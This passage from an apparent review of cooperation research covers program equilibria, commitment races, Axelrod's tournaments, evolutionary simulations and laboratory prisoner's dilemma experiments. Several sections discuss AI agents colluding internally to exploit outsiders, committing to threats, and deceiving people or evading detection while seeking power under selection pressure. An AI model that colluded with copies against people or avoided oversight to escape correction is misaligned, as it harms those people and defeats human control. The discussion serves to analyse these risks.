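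FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, though it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and design PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A program that is better at predicting others can thus identify and exploit those that can't retaliate, while still having reason to cooperate with those that can.

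### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. But a program can still run the network if it can avoid the endless loop.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain ends after about a hundred levels on average. Every level above copies that cooperation, so both real programs cooperate. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates only 1% of the time, so the defector averages 1.04 points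 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Cooper and colleagues explain that these programs in effect simulate a repeated game. The 99% chance of another simulation acts as a discount factor of 0.99, and each program responds to the previous simulated move as tit for tat would. The shadow of the future is entirely simulated, so it supports cooperation even if the real game has only one round. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other.

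With three players, each program must simulate two others, and each of those must simulate two more. If each simulation has a 1% chance of stopping, it starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the process can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when every chain stops. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that exact matching can.

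### What reading code leaves unsettled

Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for program games, restricted to average payoffs that the players can produce by choosing independently. When players can read each other's code, the theorem no longer requires them to be patient, but a fair outcome is still only one of many possible equilibria.

Suppose player A submits a program that cooperates half the time if player B submits one particular program, and defects otherwise. B submits that program, which always cooperates with A's program and defects against any other. A averages 4 points and B averages 1.5. If either player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

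There is also no best program to submit. Barasz and colleagues observe that a program can reward or punish another for any feature of its code, so for any program a player chooses, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program specifically. They add that in more complicated games, the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no way to resolve it.

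Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that each player might choose a program suited to an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and the programs might then fail to cooperate at all. The designers therefore need some way to agree on an equilibrium, which transparency alone does not provide.

The model also assumes that the code each player reads is the code the other player will run. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same assumption when they suggest that two superintelligences could trust each other after inspecting each other's decision processes. Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, caution that their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a single round, because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and the necessary computations may be far too long.

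Partial information may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues model programs that have only partial information about their opponents, such as the fact that both are AI systems from the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could support and the cooperation that resulted when successful programs spread through a population.

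### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments creates its own danger. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10.

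In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does better by swerving. Both drivers therefore want to throw theirs away first, and if they do it at once, they crash. The equivalent among AI systems would be two agents that each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives in.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who judge every choice by its consequences are prone to commitment races. They don't care whether the other side created the situation through malicious behaviour, so they will give in to a bully whenever resisting would leave them worse off. Other agents can exploit this by committing early. Waiting to learn more then becomes risky, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

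In *Chicken*, as in extortion, understanding an opponent is a disadvantage if the opponent can't change its behavior and you can change yours. If B can predict A accurately, A can win simply by being the kind of agent that never backs down, even before it has made any visible commitment, because B will foresee this and yield. B might have done better if it couldn't predict A.

The April 2025 online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still held the much weaker view that the proposed solution might stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

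Clifton suggests a more moderate commitment, in which an agent binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular division of the prize. In the driving example, players who randomise in equilibrium drive on 10% of the time and average −0.1, so both would prefer to commit to terms worth 0 to each. But if one agent's fairness rule gives it 60% of the prize and the other's calls for an even split, both will carry out their threats. Clifton therefore proposes committing to a bargaining procedure that allows several offers, which would be less likely to fail over a small disagreement.

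### Which abilities help and which hinder

Clifton singles out three abilities that could change how AI systems deal with each other: making credible commitments, modifying themselves, and modelling other agents. None of them reliably favours cooperation. An agent that can bind itself can promise to honour a settlement even after it grows stronger, which would prevent the wars that Fearon and Powell trace to broken promises. The same agent can also make believable threats that it would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

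Transparency also has mixed effects. A country that monitors its rival closely may discover the rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but the device is worth building as a threat only if the other side can see it. Clifton notes that even if two robots read each other's programs, each still needs to verify that the other will press the button its program chooses.

Modelling others can let strangers cooperate even if they will never meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a trust game. Player 1 can send player 2 $10, which triples to $30, and player 2 can then return any amount. A selfish player 2 would normally return nothing, so player 1 would send nothing. But if player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding whether to send the money, player 2 can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real recipient.

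Suppose player 1 runs this test with probability r, and sends the money if player 2 passes or if there is no test. A player 2 that always returns $15 ends up with $15, while one that never returns anything gets 30(1−r) dollars on average. Returning the money is therefore more profitable when r is above one half. Neither player needs to expect another round, but player 2 must believe that r is that high.

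AI systems may also meet copies of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an agent could cooperate because it reasons that its copy will probably make the same choice. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too, but not under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

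An agent can reduce the damage from threats by modifying itself. Clifton describes a proposal in which an agent adopts an extra "surrogate" goal that it doesn't really value, and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. In his example, a target loses 5 if it gives in to a threat, and 10 if it refuses and the threatener carries it out. If the threatener targets the surrogate goal instead, carrying out the threat harms nothing the target really values. For this to work, the threatener must believe that the target will respond to the surrogate threat as it would to a real one, and the surrogate must not make threats much more attractive.

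Agents could also give up dangerous options in small, verifiable steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side continues only because the other does. AI agents could take turns adding lines of code that rule out particular actions. This doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and it is computationally hard in general to determine whether it can.

Human law treats promises and threats differently. Courts enforce contracts, and Clifton cites evidence that this has greatly increased the gains from trade. But the law does not usually let people commit to a threat by arranging to go to prison if they fail to carry it out. If AI systems can bind themselves without courts, they will be able to commit to both promises and threats, unless their designers or other institutions find a way to allow the promises and prevent the threats.

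## Computer tournaments and simulated evolution

Promises, threats and readable code help a player deal with one particular opponent. In a population, a strategy meets many different opponents, and its success depends on which kinds are common. Researchers have studied this by running tournaments between computer programs and letting the successful ones multiply to see which kinds take over.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

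In 1979 Axelrod invited specialists in the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs. He received 14 and added one that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per game.

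Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. In the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, the eight nice programs take the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

The nice programs earned about 600 points against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, mainly two that Axelrod called kingmakers. One of these, Downing, opened with two defections. Tit for tat defected twice in response, returned to cooperating once Downing did, and scored 597 against it. Grim trigger, which James Friedman had entered, defected for the rest of the game after Downing's first defection. It scored 207 against Downing and came seventh overall.

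*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a second tournament, with 62 entrants who had seen the results of the first. This time they did not know how long matches would last. Under the rules, each match had a 0.346% chance of ending after every move, a δ of about 0.997. But Axelrod actually drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, and only one of the bottom fifteen was.

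Axelrod credited tit for tat's win to four properties. It avoids needless conflict by being nice, discourages repeated defection by retaliating, restores cooperation by forgiving, and has a rule clear enough for opponents to recognise and adapt to.

How well a strategy did in Axelrod's tournaments depended heavily on which other programs were entered. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It was entered in the second and came 24th. By then the entrants included programs such as Tester, which defects at the start and then cooperates if the other player retaliates. If the other player doesn't, Tester defects in every other round, and tit for two tats never retaliates. Tester finished 46th, so an exploitative program can lower another program's score without doing well itself.

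### When exploiters run out of prey

After running tournaments with a fixed field of programs, Axelrod simulated a field that changed over generations. In each generation, a program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mix. By the fiftieth generation, the programs that had finished in the bottom third of the tournament had almost disappeared.

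One exploiter, Harrington, had come eighth in the tournament and was the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice. Its share grew for about 200 generations, until the programs it exploited had mostly died out. After that it could not keep up with the nice programs, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. Tit for tat then had the largest share.

The same thing happens with only three strategies. Suppose Always Defect, tit for tat and Always Cooperate each start with a third of the population at δ = 0.9, and each multiplies in proportion to its score. Always Defect averages 24.7 points at first, against 23 for tit for tat and 20 for Always Cooperate, so its share rises from 33% to 41% over four generations. By then Always Cooperate has shrunk to 20% of the population, and Always Defect averages 19.6 points against 21.3 for tit for tat. Always Defect then declines until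 it vanishes.

The outcome depends on the initial share of retaliators. If tit for tat starts at 2% and the other two strategies split the rest, the defectors eliminate the unconditional cooperators and then take over the whole population. Exploiters can also survive if something keeps replenishing the strategies they exploit. Axelrod's simulation did not replenish strategies or introduce new ones, so it could show which existing programs would last but not whether a new one could displace them.

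### Changing the format and the field

Rapoport and colleagues tested how much the first result depended on the tournament's format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these 756,756 contests, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%.

The score table suggests why. Each of those two programs earned 600 points against tit for tat and left it with 595, the scores that result from defecting in the last two rounds of 200. This was sometimes enough to win a final among nice programs by a single point. The eight nice programs together still won 99.7% of the contests, so the replays are evidence against a special role for tit for tat but not against niceness.

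Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that other payoffs would have produced a different winner. They propose a game in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round and a lone defector takes 200 points from its victim. One betrayal would erase the victim's earnings from 200 rounds of cooperation. They did not run this tournament, but their suspicion fits the equilibrium models, in which large temptations and large losses both make cooperation harder to sustain.

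Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code for the second tournament and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which had originally come third, won 31%. It plays much like tit for tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it also checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile.

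They then added strategies from a modern library to the field. Their results and those of *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) show how tit for tat's success depends on the company it keeps:

| Field | How tit for tat did |
|---|---|
| The original 63 programs | Won 63% of runs |
| One modern strategy added | Won 85% of the possible tournaments |
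| Three modern strategies added | Won 61% |
| Four modern strategies added | Won 75% |
| The original programs and over 200 modern ones | Finished below 16th |
| 176 strategies from the modern library | Won none of 50,000 runs |

The original field was unusually favorable to reciprocators. Its programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit for tat or to do well with it. Tit for tat's second win is weaker evidence than it looks, because its first win had influenced the design of the programs it faced.

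### A team that fed its own winner

A 2004 rerun allowed each entrant to submit many programs. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and colluded to raise the score of one of them. The team's programs took the top three places.

A winner of this kind defects while its teammates cooperate, so it earns close to 5 points a round against them instead of 3. In a field of 223, help from 57 teammates would raise its average by about half a point. That is a large advantage, since only 0.14 points separate first place from fifteenth in the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament.

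The scheme would fail in Axelrod's evolving population. The feeders score very low, so they would die out and the winner would lose its advantage. The scheme works when one owner controls the whole team, cares only about the team's highest score, and can keep supplying feeders. An AI developer running many copies of an agent might be in that position, and its agents could cooperate perfectly with each other while exploiting everyone else.

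### What winners have in common

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, looked for traits that help in many fields. They drew random groups of between 3 and 195 strategies and ran about 45,600 tournaments, with different match lengths, chances of ending and rates of error. No strategy did well in all of them, but the winners tended to share five traits:

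- They were nice when matches were long and errors rare.
- They retaliated readily in short matches and were more generous when there were errors.
- They were a little envious, which here means willing to outscore an opponent.
- They were clever.
- They adapted to their surroundings, and usually cooperated about as often as the average player.

Two of these traits contradict Axelrod's advice not to be envious or too clever. In tournaments with no errors and a fixed number of rounds, researchers had trained ten of the fifteen best strategies by machine. Earlier work had found that such strategies cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones.

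These strategies had an advantage because their training and tournament opponents came from the same library. The five traits also correlate with success but do not necessarily cause it. For example, tit for tat cooperates about as often as the average player because it copies whoever it meets. A player who matched that average by defecting at random would not do as well.

Clever strategies gained part of their advantage in these tournaments by finding opponents that didn't retaliate effectively. A field of only highly capable agents would presumably contain fewer such opponents, so the trained strategies would gain less from exploiting others, and more of their score would come from cooperating with their equals.

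### How a few reciprocators gain a foothold

Axelrod's population started with many nice programs. Cooperation is harder to establish in a population where everyone defects. At δ = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 points in each match, while the defectors earn 10 from one another, so tit-for-tat dies out.

A small group can succeed if its members meet each other often enough. Suppose tit-for-tat players are rare but a fraction k of their meetings are with each other. They earn 30 points in those meetings and 9 in the rest, while almost all of the defectors' meetings are with other defectors. Tit for tat spreads when

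30k + 9(1−k) > 10

which means k > 1/21, or just under 5%. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used this kind of clustering in 1981 to explain how reciprocity could begin in a world without it. Neighbours and relatives naturally meet more often than strangers do.

If players meet at random, defectors also meet reciprocators and earn 14 points each time. Tit for tat then needs more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, the same share worked out earlier for a mixed field. At δ = 0.99 both thresholds fall to about 0.5%.

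Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. A defector who enters a population of tit-for-tat players earns 14 points per match, while they earn 30 with each other. Defectors who enter as a group do even worse, because they earn only 10 when they meet each other. A few reciprocators can therefore invade a population of defectors, but the reverse isn't possible unless something else has changed the population of reciprocators first.

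### Why no strategy stays on top

In 1984 Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable when players value the future enough.

Boyd and Lorberbaum reason that two strategies can behave identically toward each other and differently toward a third. Tit for tat and tit for two tats cooperate in every round when they meet. Suppose a few players of suspicious tit for tat join them, a strategy that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat falls into alternating retaliation with the newcomer and earns 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27, so it spreads while tit for tat declines. A different newcomer, such as Tester, would have favoured tit for tat. Whatever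 strategy is common, some mixture of newcomers can make it decline.

García and van Veelen prove that if players are patient enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded indirectly, by newcomers that arrive one after another. A neutral newcomer, which earns exactly as much as the residents, can become common by luck. A strategy that could not have invaded before may then succeed.

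Cooperation can break down through the spread of Always Cooperate, as described earlier. Defection can also give way to cooperation, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates. Among defectors, suspicious tit for tat also defects in every round, so it can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move can draw suspicious tit for tat into lasting cooperation. At δ = 0.9, this strategy earns 27 points against suspicious tit for tat and 8.1 against a defector. Its average exceeds the residents' 10 points once suspicious tit for tat makes up about a tenth of the population.

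The four strategies' payoffs give these thresholds for each route:

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Always Cooperate that lets defectors into a tit-for-tat population | 44% | 49% |
| Share of suspicious tit for tat that lets cooperation into a population of defectors | 10% | 1% |

On these two routes, it takes much more random change to destroy cooperation than to start it, and the difference grows as agents become more patient. Other routes may be shorter, so we can't use these figures to work out how long a real population would spend in each state.

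To see whether indirect invasions matter in practice, García and van Veelen simulated populations of programs that could grow to any complexity. In each generation, programs played in random pairs, left offspring in proportion to their scores, and occasionally mutated. The populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions caused over 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations of more than 500 programs, and almost all of them in populations of 1,000.

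García and van Veelen conclude that intelligence alone cannot stop these cycles. Their proof covers every deterministic strategy, including ones too complex for any computer, so a more intelligent resident would also be vulnerable to the right sequence of newcomers. They think the kinds of newcomer that appear, and how often, matter more than the strategies' intelligence.

The theorem shows that cycles are always possible, but clever strategies might still keep a population cooperative for far longer between collapses. Neutral drift also requires newcomers to earn exactly as much as residents, which rarely happens when players sometimes make mistakes.

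### Retaliation makes cooperation harder to dislodge

Even if every strategy can eventually be displaced, some are harder to displace than others. In 1997 Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak asked how large a share of the population a strategy needs so that no group of newcomers can make it shrink. They proved that when players are patient enough, strategies that are nice and retaliate need the smallest share, while pure defection needs the largest.

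At δ = 0.99, for example, Always Defect must make up more than 99.5% of the population to resist tit for tat. Tit for tat can resist defectors with a much smaller share. If the rest of the population always cooperates, a new defector will do worse than tit for tat once tit for tat makes up just over half of the population.

The same share protects tit for tat against newcomers like the Southampton team. Suppose the newcomers defect in the first round as a signal, then cooperate forever with anyone who gave the same signal and defect forever against everyone else. At δ = 0.99, a newcomer earns 298 points against another newcomer and 104 against a tit-for-tat player. Tit for tat earns 300 against itself and 99 against a newcomer, so it does better than the newcomers once it makes up slightly more than half the population.

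Bendor and Swistak's result is compatible with García and van Veelen's. A large majority of reciprocators can resist any single small invasion, but neutral newcomers can shrink that majority over many generations. Retaliation therefore gives cooperation a wide margin of safety, which lasts only if something stops unconditional cooperators from accumulating.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Mistakes set off cycles of retaliation that lower tit for tat's score. Knight and colleagues found that when each move had a 1% chance of error, average cooperation among the original programs fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

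Generous tit for tat reduces the damage by forgiving some defections at random. If it forgives a third of the time, an accidental defection leads to two more on average before cooperation returns. But an opponent can exploit too much forgiveness. Defecting once gains 2 points now and, if the other player retaliates, costs 3 points in the next round. With a probability q of forgiveness, this deters defection only when

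q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ)

which allows forgiveness 26% of the time at δ = 0.9 and 33% at δ = 0.99. Patient players can afford to be more forgiving, because they take the next round's punishment more seriously.

Win-stay, lose-shift instead repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, earn 1 point each, and go back to cooperating. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This exploitation prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading by random drift and making the population vulnerable to defectors.

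The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it keeps trying to cooperate with players who never will. Against Always Defect it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. At δ = 0.9 the defector earns a discounted total of 31.1 points, slightly more than the 30 that win-stay, lose-shift earns against its own kind. With the usual payoffs, a defector can invade it directly at any δ below 1. If the temptation payoff were 4 points instead of 5, the defector would earn only 25.8 at δ = 0.9 and could not invade.

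Mistakes also weaken the proof that no strategy is evolutionarily stable. If players never make mistakes, two strategies can differ in how they respond to a defection without this affecting their scores. Mistakes make such differences matter, and Boyd showed in 1989 that some strategies can then be evolutionarily stable. A small number of mistakes can therefore help cooperation last, provided the common strategy recovers from them quickly.

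### An agent that works out what its opponents want

Most of these strategies follow a fixed rule about recent moves. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers what kind of player its partner is from how the partner has behaved.

The agent values its own payoff plus the partner's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to the partner being the same kind of agent. It will therefore give up 1 point to give the partner 3 if that probability exceeds one third. The probability starts at one half, so the agent opens generously, and it updates the probability by Bayes' rule after each move. It also estimates what the partner believes about it, which lets it tell justified retaliation from unprovoked selfishness.

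Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the agent into simulated populations with other strategies, including Always Defect, Always Cooperate, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift and an extortionate strategy. The agent became the most common strategy in nearly all the settings they tried, including many where defectors had prevailed without it. The simpler cooperative strategies failed when errors exceeded about 10% of moves, while the new agent withstood two to three times that rate.

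Very short matches and very frequent errors still favoured defectors, because the agent had too little reliable evidence. In a separate experiment with constantly changing games, selfish players won when pairs met fewer than three times. When players never met twice and had to rely on watching others, misperceiving 7.5% of what they saw was enough for selfish players to win.

These results limit García and van Veelen's claim about cleverness but don't refute it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues measured the share of time each strategy prevailed, and their populations could still cycle. Understanding others better can apparently make cooperative periods longer and more common, even if it cannot make them permanent.

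The agent also had an easier task than a real one would, because it chose among a fixed list of types that included every type it met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate the agent's behaviour without adopting its values. That is plausible for a player who must show its intentions repeatedly. But none of the listed types cooperated sincerely for many rounds while waiting for one decisive chance to defect. A player of that type could behave exactly like the reciprocator until the chance came, and inference from its past moves would not expose it.

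### What happens to extortion in a population

An extortioner does well against a player who gives in, but in a population it also meets other extortioners. In the earlier example, where the extortioner demands three times its opponent's gain, it averages 3.73 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, who averages 1.91. Two extortioners playing each other average only 1 point each.

Extortioners spread at first in a population of unconditional cooperators, because an extortioner earns 3.73 against a cooperator, while cooperators earn 3 against each other. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and they stop gaining once they make up four ninths of the population. A newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 in a population of extortioners, where the residents earn 1, but would earn nothing among pure defectors. Extortion can therefore help a population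 move from defection to cooperation.

In 2013, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortioners in reasonably large populations help cooperation evolve but do not last themselves. In very small populations, they can survive. They also do well when two separate populations play against each other, because members of the same population then never face one another. In that case, extortion benefits the population that adapts more slowly, since the faster one learns to give in.

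Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in the same year that evolution in large populations favours generous strategies, which are related to extortion but accept a lower score than their opponent when cooperation is incomplete. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that extortioners could survive if they recognised each other and cooperated among themselves. Their opponents could evolve to imitate the signal they use to recognise each other, so this protection might not last. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that extortioners are effective invaders but poor at resisting invasion because they try to exploit one another and so fail to form a cooperative group.

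These results assume that extortioners meet one another. A single powerful agent that deals only with many weaker ones would not face that limit. Its victims could still refuse its terms, but simulated evolution tends to favor giving in, because each victim earns more that way.

### Would selection favour selfish AI agents?

A prominent argument about advanced AI is that natural selection will favour selfish agents. Selection can act on anything that varies, gets copied and differs in success, including AI agents. Companies and armed forces will copy the agents that serve them best, and competition will push them to let agents make more decisions. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better. On this argument, the agents that spread will deceive people and seek power, even if nobody designs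 them to.

Tournaments and simulations show that selection for high scores need not produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Tit for tat helps its partners and spreads because helping them raises its own score. Harrington exploited weaker strategies and died out as they disappeared, while extortioners scored poorly against each other, which limited their spread. If AI agents deal repeatedly with partners who remember what they did and can withdraw, selection may favour agents that keep their agreements.

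But the same evidence supports the argument under other conditions. Short matches and frequent errors favour defectors. The machine-trained winners cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, so selection among AI agents could produce agents that cooperate reliably with each other and exploit people. The Southampton programs show that a group can defeat outsiders by cooperating internally. Where populations cycle between cooperation and defection, even a brief return of defection could do permanent damage if AI agents were very powerful at the time.

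The results of selection depend heavily on who decides which agents get copied. In a tournament, the organiser chooses the scoring rule, and scoring by total points instead of matches won can move an agent from first place to last. Developers, customers and regulators make a similar choice when they decide which AI agents to keep using. If they can detect harmful behaviour and stop copying the agents responsible, they change which traits spread. An agent that avoids detection escapes this pressure, so it matters whether an agent obeys the law or only avoids getting caught.

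By the same argument, the evidence from reciprocity might not apply to AI agents. Even selfish people depend on other people, but AI agents might eventually stop depending on them. In every simulation described here, an exploiter's score came from the players it exploited, so it scored less when they died out or stopped cooperating. An agent that did not need human partners would lose nothing when they withdrew, and retaliation by people would no longer affect which agents spread.

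## Laboratory experiments with people

People have to work out what to do, predict what the other player will do, and carry out their plan without mistakes, whereas a simulated player keeps its strategy until selection replaces it. Some laboratory experiments have measured players' intelligence, so they provide the most direct evidence on whether more capable players cooperate more.

### An uncertain last round

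Laboratory subjects can't play forever, so experimenters end each match at random. After every round, a computer draws a number that determines whether the match continues, which it does with probability δ. Players therefore never know that a round is the last. At δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. When the economist Pedro Dal Bó asked his subjects how many rounds to expect at this δ, more than half gave the exact answer, and the average guess was 3.8.

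Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. Each of their subjects played one match per condition against a programmed strategy. When the chance of another round rose from 10.5% to 89.5%, first-round cooperation increased only from 19% to 36%. In their second experiment, people cooperated most when the chance of another round was 50%, the middle value. Roth still called the evidence equivocal in 1995.

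Later experimenters let people play many matches, with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 such papers, which cover 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. From these data they estimated how people would have played Roth and Murnighan's game with more practice:

| Cooperation in the opening round | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
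| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for the first match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first match, people cooperate about 14 percentage points more often when they expect a long future together than when they expect a short one. By the fifteenth match, the difference is 61 points. With practice, people learn to cooperate when the future is long and to defect when it is short. The estimate for the fifteenth match is less certain because fewer than half of the subjects played that many.

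Much of what people learn seems to be about each other. If a subject's last partner had opened with cooperation, the subject was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next match, usually with someone else. This makes sense because the last partner's behavior is a clue to how others in the room will play. But subjects also responded to luck. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of 5, though the length of one match did not predict the length of the next. A few early matches can therefore lead two groups playing the same game to cooperate at different rates.

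### When cooperation is possible and when it is common

Dal Bó and Fréchette compared how often people opened with cooperation in games where it could be an equilibrium, and in games where it was also risk dominant, or worthwhile at even odds:

| Condition | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
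| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

People learned to stop cooperating when cooperation was not an equilibrium. When it was, only about half cooperated, so players do not reliably settle on the best equilibrium available. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single round.

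Risk dominance isn't enough for high cooperation either, because the averages hide large differences between games. The basin of attraction of Always Defect, which is the confidence in the other player that cooperation requires, accounts for much of the variation. These are some of the games in the pooled data, with the basin worked out from their payoffs:

| δ | Gain from defecting on a cooperator (g) | Loss from cooperating with a defector (ℓ) | Basin of Always Defect | Opening cooperation in the seventh match |
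|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 23% | 44% |
| 0.875 | 2 or 0.5 | 2 or 3.5 | 29% or 35% | 30–35% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 80% | 5% or less |

The game in the last row has the same g and ℓ as the earlier example in which the sucker's payoff fell to −15. Only 20 people played it, so the exact rate is unreliable, but they behaved as the theory of doubt predicts.

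Researchers have also worked out which strategies people use, by fitting strategies to their choices or by asking them to write a strategy down. Always Defect, tit for tat and grim trigger account for most play. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked for written strategies in a game with a large temptation to defect, the share choosing Always Defect fell from 53% at δ = 0.5 to 14% at δ = 0.9.

Always Cooperate was rare, at 8% or less in 16 of the 17 conditions listed and 24% in the other. In simulated evolution, reciprocators become vulnerable when unconditional cooperators multiply among them. Laboratory groups seldom contain enough unconditional cooperators for this to happen, at least during a session of an hour or two.

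### When everyone knows the last round

People also cooperate in matches of fixed length, even though reasoning backward from the last round implies that they should defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one. The earlier results had seemed to conflict, because with experience people defected earlier in some experiments and later in others.

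Embrey and colleagues found that learning affects cooperation in two opposing ways. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they adopt what the paper calls threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as the other player does, up to some chosen round, and defect from then on. This reduces early defections. But once most people play this way, each gains by defecting slightly before the other, so the first defection comes earlier from match to match. In short matches the second effect soon dominates. In matches of eight or ten rounds, people became more likely to open with cooperation as they gained experience, even though cooperation had usually collapsed by the last round.

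One popular explanation for cooperation in longer matches is that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues found more support for a simpler one, which is that a longer match makes successful cooperation worth more while the possible loss in the first round stays the same. For a match of H rounds, comparing grim trigger with Always Defect gives a basin of

p = ℓ / (H − 1 − g + ℓ)

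With the usual payoffs this is 20% for four rounds and about 6% for ten, the same as in matches of equal average length that end at random. In their new experiment, Embrey and colleagues compared two games that differed in length but had the same basin. Cooperation in the first round was similar in both games throughout the experiment.

A random ending still helps sustain cooperation, because it removes the known final round from which cooperation unravels. Dal Bó found more cooperation in matches that ended at random than in fixed-length matches with the same expected number of rounds. The final round of a fixed-length match is the simplest laboratory test of what people do when the other player can no longer retaliate. In most of the experiments, cooperation in that round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level.

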